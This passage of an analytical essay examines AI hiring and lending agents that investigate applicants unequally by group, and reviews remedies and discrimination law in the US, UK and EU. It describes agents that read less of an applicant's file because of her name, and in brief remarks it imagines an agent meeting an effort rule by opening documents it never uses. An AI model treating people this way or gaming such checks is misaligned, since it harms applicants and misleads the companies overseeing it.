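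Cai and colleagues also ran a simulation on the German credit data. They assumed that the lender had full information about homeowners but initially knew only the average creditworthiness of people who did not own their homes. Investigating someone cost $100. When the lender had to produce $50,000 of value through loans to non-owners, choosing whom to investigate raised the total value across both groups by 17%, from $102,000 to $119,000. Because the researchers assumed the difference in information, the simulation shows what selective investigation can achieve under those conditions, but not how often real lenders face them.

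The lending rule is to investigate applicants when the result could change the decision. The same reasoning led the employer in the attention model to ignore the disadvantaged group. Here it favors a closer look, because applicants without credit histories vary a lot in ways the lender can discover. An efficient rule can therefore help or neglect a disadvantaged group, depending on how far the group's average is from the threshold and how much there is to learn about its members.

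Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, extend the argument from one case to learning across many. They used 88,666 applications to a large American company, which rejected 95% of applicants at the résumé stage, to compare the company's recruiters with two programs that choose whom to interview. One program picks the applicants with the best predicted chance of being hired. The other adds a bonus for uncertainty, so if two applicants have the same predicted chance, it picks the one it knows less about. An interview benefits the applicant and also lets the company investigate further.

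| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Interviewees the company hires |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Program without the bonus | 4.2% | 32% |
| Program with the bonus | 24.3% | 27% |

The company never used either program, so the researchers estimated the programs' hiring rates from similar applicants whom the company had interviewed. The rates also measure whom the company wanted to hire and who accepted, not who did the job well. Exploration explains why one program would have interviewed far more Black and Hispanic applicants than the other with little or no reduction in its hiring rate. It doesn't explain the improvement over the recruiters, because both programs seem to have predicted who would be hired better than the recruiters did.

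### Using the group to set the effort

One objection is that giving a group more attention because of its race is itself group-based treatment. For example, Li and colleagues' program used applicants' race as an input and gave Asian applicants smaller bonuses, partly because Asian applicants were very common in the data. An Asian applicant could therefore miss an interview that she would have received with the same record and a different race. This meets Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of discrimination, though whether the law permits it is a separate question.

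Extra effort can also harm the people it is supposed to help. Bakker and colleagues warn that a program whose predictions are less certain for minority applicants will collect more information about them, which adds to the privacy burden on communities that may already face too much surveillance. People with few existing records could also have to submit more documents for an insurance claim.

Equal effort isn't neutral either, as a defender could point out, because it leaves one group with more mistakes. That is a good reason to reject it as a general standard, but it doesn't show that the agent needs to know anyone's race. Noriega-Campero and colleagues' results suggest that the individual's file is usually a better guide to how much work a case needs. An agent that does more work on every thin file will still do more for groups whose files are often thin, but it won't add checks to a full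 file or skip them on a thin one because of the applicant's group.

The exception is evidence that is less reliable for one group in a way the file doesn't show. Replacing that evidence, such as the skills test in the earlier example, would often be better than collecting more of it from that group. If no better evidence exists, the company has to choose between accuracy and effort that doesn't depend on group.

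### Hiding the group until the work is done

Hiding an applicant's group from the agent until it finishes investigating directly addresses the cause of unequal deliberation. In the attention model, this helps a disadvantaged group when the default is rejection, as in most hiring, but it can hurt in some other markets. Hiding the group is harder with an agent than with a form, because the agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. A company could have the agent read a redacted file and list the documents it wants to open and the questions it wants to ask. Software would then carry out the whole list, and the agent would see the name only afterwards.

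The rest of the file may still reveal the group. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested nine language models on 620 versions of résumés for professional jobs in Sydney. The versions differed only in a final section, on topics such as community work and interests, that suggested the applicant was Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese. The models identified the intended background 76% of the time overall. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but their success rates ranged from 9% to 69% when the clues were subtle.

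The clues had almost no effect on how the models scored the applicants. Any common difference between the minority and Anglo versions was below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. But most models recommended every applicant for the shortlist, so the test had little chance of finding a difference in those recommendations.

*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) found differences in outcomes. Across 4,100 anonymised résumés designed for Singapore, the models tested favoured details associated with Chinese and White men. The languages an applicant spoke were enough to reveal ethnicity, while hobbies and activities helped to reveal gender. A company can easily delete a list of languages, but deleting all activities could remove useful evidence of an applicant's experience.

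Even word choice can reveal a person's group. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found that simple classifiers could often tell an applicant's gender from German résumés written by language models, even after researchers had removed names and made the wording gender-neutral. Ethnicity was much harder to recover. The classifiers relied on small differences in the choice of synonyms, so a company that has a language model rewrite applications before screening may add clues that were not in the originals.

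These experiments measured guesses, scores or decisions, not how much an agent investigates. An agent could also learn an applicant's group in ways that a model reading one résumé could not. A referee may write "she", and the agent needs some identifying details to look up a former job. The company would therefore need to redact what the agent's tools return as well as the original file.

Hiding applicants' group membership from a program can also prevent it from correcting past neglect. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the program with the exploration bonus, the Black and Hispanic share of interviewees fell from 24% to 14%. This was still higher than the share among interviewees chosen by recruiters, and the estimated hiring rate fell only slightly.

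### Minimum investigation and compulsory evidence

A company could instead require the agent to do a minimum amount of work on every case, for example by having software reject any verdict that the agent gives before opening two documents. In the cherry-picking example, this would roughly halve the acceptance gap.

Indirect evidence suggests that a fixed minimum may sacrifice little accuracy. *Know Before You Fetch* (2026), which tested questions with answers to look up rather than decisions about people, examined how many passages of text a language model should retrieve before answering. When the budget was below one passage per question, giving more passages to questions the model was unsure about helped in all seven main tests. With larger budgets, giving every question two or three passages was often hard to improve on.

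Requiring a minimum amount of review for each applicant can fail to equalize consideration because the agent chooses how to meet the requirement. It might open one applicant's work samples and another's formatting instructions, or do the required work for everyone and then keep investigating only some. If the minimum includes asking people for documents, it also increases the burden on everyone. In lemon-dropping markets, where most applicants are accepted and only the weakest are screened out, a company may therefore also need to limit the number of requests.

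Requiring particular evidence, such as references and work samples, prevents the agent from satisfying the rule with useless documents. The online evaluators studied by Coffman and colleagues made fewer mistakes when they had to see every signal, but they still interpreted the signals differently depending on the candidate's group. An AI agent might do the same, or it might open the evidence and ignore it.

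The choice of which evidence an AI must read can also put one group at a disadvantage. Cai and colleagues cite a survey in which about one in seven American households had an unmet need for small loans, often because they had little or no formal credit history. Most of these households had regular income and usually paid their bills on time. Requiring every loan agent to read credit reports would provide almost no information about them, whereas requiring it to read electricity and phone bills could help.

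*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) advises companies not to rely on prompts alone to remove hiring bias, although telling the agent to treat everyone equally is easier. It recommends changing the model's internal representations, the patterns of activity that encode information. Tan and colleagues found that asking the agent to explain itself may increase bias.

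### Rewarding exploration and logging effort

A bonus for trying people the agent knows little about is one of the best-supported remedies here, although the evidence is about how agents choose between people, not how thoroughly they read a file. The bonus made most language models spread jobs more evenly in Wu and colleagues' invented town, and it increased the diversity of interviewees in Li and colleagues' simulations. It also did much better than a quota. When Li and colleagues took the program that had no bonus and required its interviewees to match the racial make-up of the applicants, its estimated hiring rate fell to about 10%. They think this was because the quota required a steady number of people from each group, regardless of who had applied recently.

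The bonus works only if the company tells its agent how the people it chose turned out, because otherwise the agent can't learn from trying them. Someone also has to decide what counts as unfamiliar. If the agent treats race as a reason for uncertainty, the objection to group-based effort applies again. If it uses only schools and previous jobs, it may give the bonus to unusual applicants from groups it already knows well.

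Logging an agent's effort by group can show a company where to look for unequal effort, though it doesn't change the agent's behaviour. The company would record each step the agent takes and compare groups on measures such as documents opened and requests sent, separately for each type of job or claim. This requires data on applicants' groups, which the company should keep where the agent can't read it. When comparing several groups, the company also has to allow for gaps that arise by chance, as Morla and colleagues showed.

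A gap between groups in the log may come from differences in the files, so the company should follow it up by testing the agent on matched sets of files. Equal averages can also hide a problem, since the agent might investigate one group's strengths and another's weaknesses. And if the company rewards the agent for equal numbers, the agent can equalize them by opening documents it doesn't use.

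## Whether disparate treatment law reaches the process of deciding

Suppose an applicant learns that an employer's AI agent did not open her references because of her name, and she sues for disparate treatment. In the United States, she must show that the employer treated her differently from other applicants, that her race or sex caused the difference, that the difference injured her in a way the law recognises, and that the employer is responsible for what its software did. Logs and matched sets could prove the different treatment. The other three elements are harder to show, and the law on them varies between statutes.

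If the agent would have advanced her after reading the references, she can argue that the employer turned her down because of her race, and use the unopened files as evidence. The claim is harder to make for the applicant without a forklift licence, whom the agent would have rejected anyway. Courts developed most of the relevant rules for human decision-makers, so applying them to an AI agent relies largely on analogy.

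### How much harm the law requires

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, forbids employers to refuse to hire people because of their race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It also forbids them to "discriminate against" anyone in the terms, conditions or privileges of employment for the same reasons. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court settled how much harm a worker must show when challenging a transfer under this second rule.

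Sergeant Jatonya Muldrow worked in a police intelligence unit until a new commander asked to replace her with a man. The department moved her to a uniformed job with the same rank and pay. She lost her regular working week, an unmarked car she could take home, and her work on priority investigations. The lower courts rejected her claim because they did not consider these changes significant. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a worker must show "some harm" to an identifiable term or condition of employment, but that the harm does not have to be significant.

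The ruling makes many claims easier, but it doesn't settle whether thin consideration is harmful. The majority still requires the employer's action to leave the worker worse off, and an applicant may be no worse off if her unread references could not have changed the decision. Three justices agreed with the result but not with the reasoning. Justice Kavanaugh would have dropped the requirement because "the discrimination is harm". Justice Thomas would have required harm that is more than trifling. Justice Alito doubted that the new test differed much from the old ones, and said that nobody claims to be harmed when a supermarket runs out of their favourite peanut butter. A critic of the forklift applicant's claim would say that leaving her references unread didn't harm her either.

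She also has to connect the harm to the "terms, conditions, or privileges of employment", which is hard for someone who never got the job. An employee seeking promotion is in a better position. In *Hishon v. King & Spalding* (1984), the Supreme Court held that if a law firm had promised to consider an associate for partnership, that consideration was a term, condition or privilege of her employment, and the firm could not deny it because of her sex. An employer whose agent reads less about women when it screens staff for promotion does something fairly similar, although the firm in *Hishon* had also refused to make the associate a partner.

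An outside applicant could try another clause of Title VII, which forbids employers to classify applicants in any way that would "tend to deprive" them of job opportunities because of race. An agent arguably does this if it uses names to decide which applications to read fully and which to read briefly. This argument rests on the statute's wording and is not settled law.

Extra scrutiny fits the *Muldrow* test better. If an agent makes an employee document her expenses more thoroughly because of her race, she loses time and convenience. Justice Kavanaugh listed both among the harms that should be enough to meet the test.

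Constitutional law offers another way to define the injury. Jacksonville required that 10% of its contracts go to minority-owned businesses, and an association of contractors sued. In *Northeastern Florida Chapter of the Associated General Contractors of America* (1993), the Supreme Court held that the injury was being unable to compete on equal terms, so the association did not have to show that any member would otherwise have won a contract.

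An applicant for a public job or benefit could argue that an agent's early stopping put her at the same kind of disadvantage. But the Jacksonville ruling was about standing, the right to bring a case, and concerned a barrier that a city had openly written into law. It doesn't make a hidden difference in how an agent reads applications unlawful, and it binds governments rather than private employers. Courts have also required the injury to involve a real competition. Schwabe (2023), a law firm's report, describes a case in which a federal court dismissed a challenge to race- and sex-based contracting criteria because the plaintiff had not named a contract he intended to bid on. Someone whose application the agent handled would not face that problem.

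### Process and outcome

Section 1981, which dates from 1866, gives everyone the same right to make and enforce contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens". It covers private contracts, including those for jobs and loans. In 2020, the Supreme Court considered what a plaintiff must prove under this law in *Comcast Corp. v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (FindLaw, 2024).

A Black-owned television network sued after Comcast refused to carry its channels. An appeals court let the claim proceed because race might have played "some role" in the refusal. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that standard and held that race must be a but-for cause, meaning that a plaintiff would not have lost the protected right if he had been white.

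The network also argued that section 1981 protects the process of reaching a contract, so Black businesses must not face extra hurdles in it. Comcast and the federal government replied that it protects only the outcome. The Court did not decide the question, because it thought either right was compatible with either standard of causation.

Justice Ginsburg, who agreed with the rule on causation, wrote separately to reject Comcast's view that section 1981 covers only the final decision. Under that view, she wrote, a lender could ask white borrowers for one reference letter and Black borrowers for five. An employer could even refuse to consider applications from Black people. The lender example involves extra scrutiny, and the employer example is the extreme form of thin consideration. No other justice joined her opinion, and it does not bind other courts.

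The answer to this open question would decide the forklift case under section 1981. If the law protects the process, the applicant need only show that the agent would have opened her references if she had been White, which a matched set tests. She loses if the law protects only the outcome, because her race made no difference to the rejection.

Two weeks later, in *Babb v. Wilkie* (2020), the Supreme Court did reach the process of deciding under a different law. The case concerned a pharmacist at a federal hospital who claimed age discrimination. The law on federal jobs requires that decisions about workers aged 40 and over "shall be made free from any discrimination based on age". The Court gave the example of two candidates for promotion, one aged 35 with a score of 90 and one aged 55 with a score of 85. The employer deducts five points from the older candidate for her age and promotes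 the younger one. The younger candidate would have been promoted anyway, but the employer has still broken the law because it treated the older one worse while making the decision.

This strongly supports the idea that unequal treatment within a decision can be unlawful even if equal treatment would have led to the same result. The majority calls such treatment "unequal consideration". Justice Thomas pointed out in dissent that Title VII's provision on federal jobs contains the same language, so the rule presumably covers race and sex too. A forklift applicant therefore has a better case if the job is with the federal government.

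Even then, she could lose. In the Court's example, the deduction was part of the score that determined the promotion. But the agent rejected her for lacking a licence, and her race affected only whether it read further. She would have to argue that leaving her references unopened was part of making the decision. The Court also said that bias at an earlier stage is not always enough. There is no violation if a subordinate recommends the younger candidate partly because of age, but the decision-maker disregards the recommendation and decides independently.

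*Babb* both helps and hurts the argument that the law governing private employers reaches the process of deciding. The Court contrasted the federal rule with the age law for private employers, and read that law's verbs, such as "refuse to hire", to "refer to end results". Title VII's main clause for private employers uses nearly the same words. In *Muldrow*, the Court later described what these verbs have in common as an "employment action", but did not say whether reading a file could be one.

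### What the trait must have caused

The laws also differ in what happens if the employer proves that the decision would have been the same.

| Law | Role the trait must have played | If the decision would have been the same |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII, private employers | A motivating factor in the challenged decision | A court can declare the practice unlawful and order the employer to stop, but cannot award damages or reinstatement |
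| Section 1981 (race) | A but-for cause of losing the protected right | The claim fails if the right covers only outcomes; open if it covers the process |
| Age law, private employers | A but-for cause of the employer's adverse action | The claim fails |
| Age law, federal jobs | A but-for cause of different treatment in making the decision | A court can order changes for the future, but not back pay or damages for the lost job |

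A "motivating factor" is one reason among several, so someone whose race counted against her alongside a legitimate reason has an easier claim under Title VII than under section 1981. Title VII still requires race to have influenced the decision itself, so the forklift applicant has the same difficulty as before.

Limits on remedies matter less to people who face extra scrutiny, because they may have lost something whatever the outcome. In *Babb*, Justice Sotomayor imagined an employer that gives a computer test only to applicants over 40. She suggested an applicant who spent money preparing for the test could recover that money even if the test did not affect the decision. The same reasoning might cover someone who paid for documents that an agent requested because of her name.

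Randomness makes but-for causation harder to prove for any one person. In the earlier example of an agent that opens fewer references under Black names, race made the difference for about 20 of the 60 Black applicants whose references stayed unopened, so the chance that it did for any particular one of them is about one in three. American civil courts generally require a plaintiff to show that a claim is more likely than not to be true. On these figures alone, none of these applicants could meet that standard, although the agent clearly treats the groups differently. The chance rises above one half only if the agent leaves references unopened more than twice as often under Black names.

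Applicants could respond that their injury was a worse chance of having their applications read, which every Black applicant suffered. The Jacksonville ruling supports this by analogy, since the contractors complained about an unequal chance rather than a lost contract. An order to change the agent would also suit this injury better than individual damages.

### The rules on lending

Lending law comes closest to covering unequal deliberation explicitly. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate in any aspect of a credit transaction, and Regulation B, the detailed rule under the act, defines what this includes. In examination procedures from July, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2026) states that the prohibitions apply to every aspect of an applicant's dealings with a lender, including "investigation procedures". This wording easily covers a loan agent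 that investigates people differently because of their names.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *Fair Lending Laws and Regulations* (2025), part of its manual for bank examiners, also treats unequal help as discrimination. In one example, two couples apply for car loans. The lender finds a court judgment on a non-minority couple's credit report, discusses it with them, learns that a court has since cancelled it, and approves the loan. The lender also finds adverse information about a minority couple, but rejects them without discussing it. The manual calls this disparate treatment in the amount of assistance and information the lender provided.

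The manual also says that lenders do not have to help applicants, but if they do, they must not discriminate in whom they help. This answers the objection that nobody has a claim to a fixed amount of attention. The manual adds that this kind of discrimination is more likely to affect people who are neither clearly qualified nor clearly unqualified, because help can change the result for them. The attention model provides a similar reason for looking hardest at people near the threshold.

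If a lender appears to have treated similar applicants differently because of a protected trait, it must explain why, and the agency may find discrimination if the explanation is not credible. A bank could have difficulty meeting this requirement if its only explanation is that the model stopped reading an application partway through.

The precedent has limits. The couples received different decisions as well as different help, so the example does not show how examiners would treat unequal help when decisions are balanced. The manual guides examiners but does not bind courts. And the lender in the example is a person who chose to speak to only one of the couples.

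These rules appear to remain in force, though the government has cut back other parts of fair-lending law. The passage on assistance also appears in the FDIC's *Fair Lending Laws and Regulations* (2024), the edition before the August 2025 changes. OBA's *Disparate impact deleted from FDIC exam manual* (2025) reports that the agency removed references to disparate impact and will now look for discrimination "only through evidence of disparate treatment". In August 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, and six other federal bodies announced that they were withdrawing earlier guidance to make clear that lenders may not discriminate on prohibited grounds.

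It is less certain how often examiners will check. Cooley's *OCC to Halt Fair Lending Exams* describes a reported internal email postponing all OCC fair-lending examinations until after January 31, 2026.

### Acting "because of" race without meaning to

An employer might accept that its agent read less about Black applicants but still deny disparate treatment because nobody intended the difference, since the developer did not program it and the recruiter did not know about it.

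*Muldrow* helps this employer because it notes that an employer must have acted for "discriminatory reasons", and that courts may treat a less harmful act as weaker evidence of intentional discrimination. The employer could argue that a tendency hidden in a model's parameters was nobody's reason for acting, and that the company adopted a neutral tool that turned out to work against one group, which is disparate impact. Lenders could make a similar argument from the CFPB's current position, which, according to KPMG (2026), is that the credit law's phrase "on the basis of" does not refer to the effects of an action.

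An applicant would reply that the agent did not apply a neutral practice, because it did one thing when it saw a White name and another when it saw a Black one. In *Comcast*, the Court explained an equal right by asking what would have happened if the plaintiff had been white, and the answer is the same whether a person or a program stopped reading. The FDIC's manual goes further, stating that disparate treatment requires no proof of prejudice or conscious intention beyond the difference in treatment.

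No precedent settles the question, since *Muldrow*, *Comcast* and *Babb* all concerned decisions made by people. The employer's position would oddly let a company avoid liability by giving decisions to software and never inspecting it. The applicant's position could make a company liable for a tendency it had no reasonable way to detect. The applicant's reading fits the words "because of" better when the name triggers the difference, but a court that sees intent as the core of disparate treatment could reasonably reject it.

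As with the moral complaint, the employer's position weakens if it knows that its AI agent deliberates unequally and chooses to keep using it unchanged. Knowledge is not the same as purpose, but a jury could more easily infer intent from that choice than from the agent's original behaviour.

The applicant must also show that the agent responded to her race and not just to her name, so she needs the same range of names and placebo comparisons that a good experiment would use.

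### Who answers for the agent

Title VII counts an employer's legal agents as part of the employer. A legal agent is a person or company that acts on another's behalf, as distinct from an AI agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that a job applicant could pursue claims against the software company Workday on the theory that it was an agent of employers who had delegated screening to its tools. The claims that went ahead concerned disparate impact, so the ruling did not address how much consideration the software gave each application.

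An employer that runs an AI agent itself can less easily deny responsibility. The software is not a separate person who could be at fault, and the employer chose it, gave it the applications and acted on its decisions. As with a test or scoring formula, the agent's treatment of applicants is most naturally seen as the employer's own. This view attributes the treatment to the employer but does not establish intent, since using a tool does not show that the employer wanted it to respond to race.

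A human reviewer may break the link, as the example of the rejected recommendation in *Babb* suggests. But the decision-maker there put the biased advice aside and decided independently. A recruiter does not decide independently by approving the agent's verdict after five seconds, or by reading only the agent's summary, which will leave out whatever the agent did not open.

Regulation B deals with shared responsibility more directly. It applies to everyone who regularly takes part in credit decisions in the ordinary course of business, which could include a company that supplies a loan agent and helps set its rules. Under the Federal Reserve's version, a company is not liable as a creditor for another creditor's violation unless it knew or had reasonable notice of the practice before it became involved. A lender whose supplier had warned it that the agent investigated applicants unequally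 could not easily rely on this exception.

### Less favourable treatment in Britain and the EU

British law covers the process more clearly. Under the Equality Act 2010, an employer discriminates directly if it treats someone less favourably than it treats or would treat others because of a protected characteristic. The act applies this to refusals to hire, and separately to "the arrangements" an employer makes for deciding whom to hire. An applicant can therefore challenge the way an agent screens people without proving that she would have got the job, though she must still show that a shorter reading of her application is less favourable treatment. Tribunals can award compensation for injured feelings as well as lost earnings.

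A good motive is no defence to a claim of direct discrimination. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people swim free once they reached state pension age, which was then 65 for men and 60 for women. A 61-year-old man had to pay, while his wife, also 61, did not. The council only wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that it had directly discriminated against him because he would have swum free if he had been a woman.

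This precedent does not fit AI agents perfectly, because the council applied a rule that had sex built into it. When a decision does not follow such a rule, British courts ask why the decision-maker acted as he did. In *Nagarajan v London Regional Transport* (1999), the House of Lords accepted that the reason could be unconscious. That helps someone whom a recruiter rejected on reflex, but the court must still find a reason in somebody's mind. In Britain, as in the United States, it is open to argument whether a model's response to a name counts as such a reason.

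The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 similarly defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably, on grounds of racial or ethnic origin, than another person "is, has been or would be" treated in a comparable situation. The definition does not mention motive, and the directive covers selection criteria and recruitment conditions as well as hiring decisions. The words "would be" allow comparison with a hypothetical person. A matched set, in which only the name changes, comes close to providing one.

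### Why the classification now matters more

An applicant who could not prove disparate treatment could once expect federal agencies to consider disparate impact instead. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on April 23, 2025, directed agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws and rules that include disparate-impact liability (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). The bank regulators then removed disparate impact from their examinations. RegReport's *‘Disparate impact’ being written out of NCUA exam, supervision processes* (2025) describes the change at the NCUA, which regulates federally insured credit unions. Banking Dive reports that the OCC made a similar change but would still act on disparate treatment.

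The CFPB went further on April 22, 2026, by changing Regulation B itself. It removed the "effects test" and declared that the credit law does not recognise disparate impact, according to its *12 CFR Part 1002*. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), the rule took effect on July 21, and it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau's reading.

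An executive order cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and workers can still bring their own cases. *Huskey v. State Farm* is a private disparate impact suit under housing law. But the Justice Department's opinion that the EEOC's interpretation is unconstitutional gives defendants a new argument. People without lawyers or money also depend most on agency enforcement.

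Suppose two lending agents each open half as many documents for Black applicants as for White ones. The first stops early whenever an applicant has a short credit history, which more of the Black applicants have, and changing an applicant's name has no effect on when it stops. The second stops early because of the names. Their logs could look identical, but federal examiners would now have grounds to pursue only the second lender. The first lender's applicants would need to bring a private claim of disparate impact, a theory that the CFPB says the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not include.

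The change could also make the second lender's problem harder to find, because lenders have less reason to compare groups in their logs if a gap alone no longer puts them at legal risk.

The same rules restrict one of the remedies, which is to let race set how much a lender's agent investigates. A lender that does this is treating people differently because of race, and applicants who receive less attention could complain. Regulation B used to leave more room for special-purpose credit programs, which help groups that lenders have underserved, but the 2026 rule forbids lenders to define such programs by race, color, national origin or sex. Basing the effort on each person's file avoids this problem.

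### What companies must record

New York City's rule on automated hiring tools requires an audit of selection rates, so an employer could comply without anyone examining what the tool read. Other rules require records that could reveal the process. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires that high-risk systems, including those that filter job applications or assess creditworthiness, be able to log events automatically, and that companies using them keep the logs for at least six months. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the start of these duties.

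An employer can store an agent's tool calls for years and never check whether it opened fewer documents for women than for men. The records would still help an applicant who sues, because she could ask the court to order the employer to hand them over.

American bank examiners already ask about tests of the process. The FDIC's *Fair Lending — Appendix* (2012) includes a checklist question on whether a bank tries to detect disparate treatment through a "self-test" or a "self-evaluation". A self-test creates new evidence, for example by sending invented customers to a branch, and the rules protect it by requiring the bank to give examiners only limited information about it. Running an agent on invented matched files would probably count as a self-test. Comparing the agent's logs for real applicants would more likely be a self-evaluation, whose findings the bank would have to share in full.
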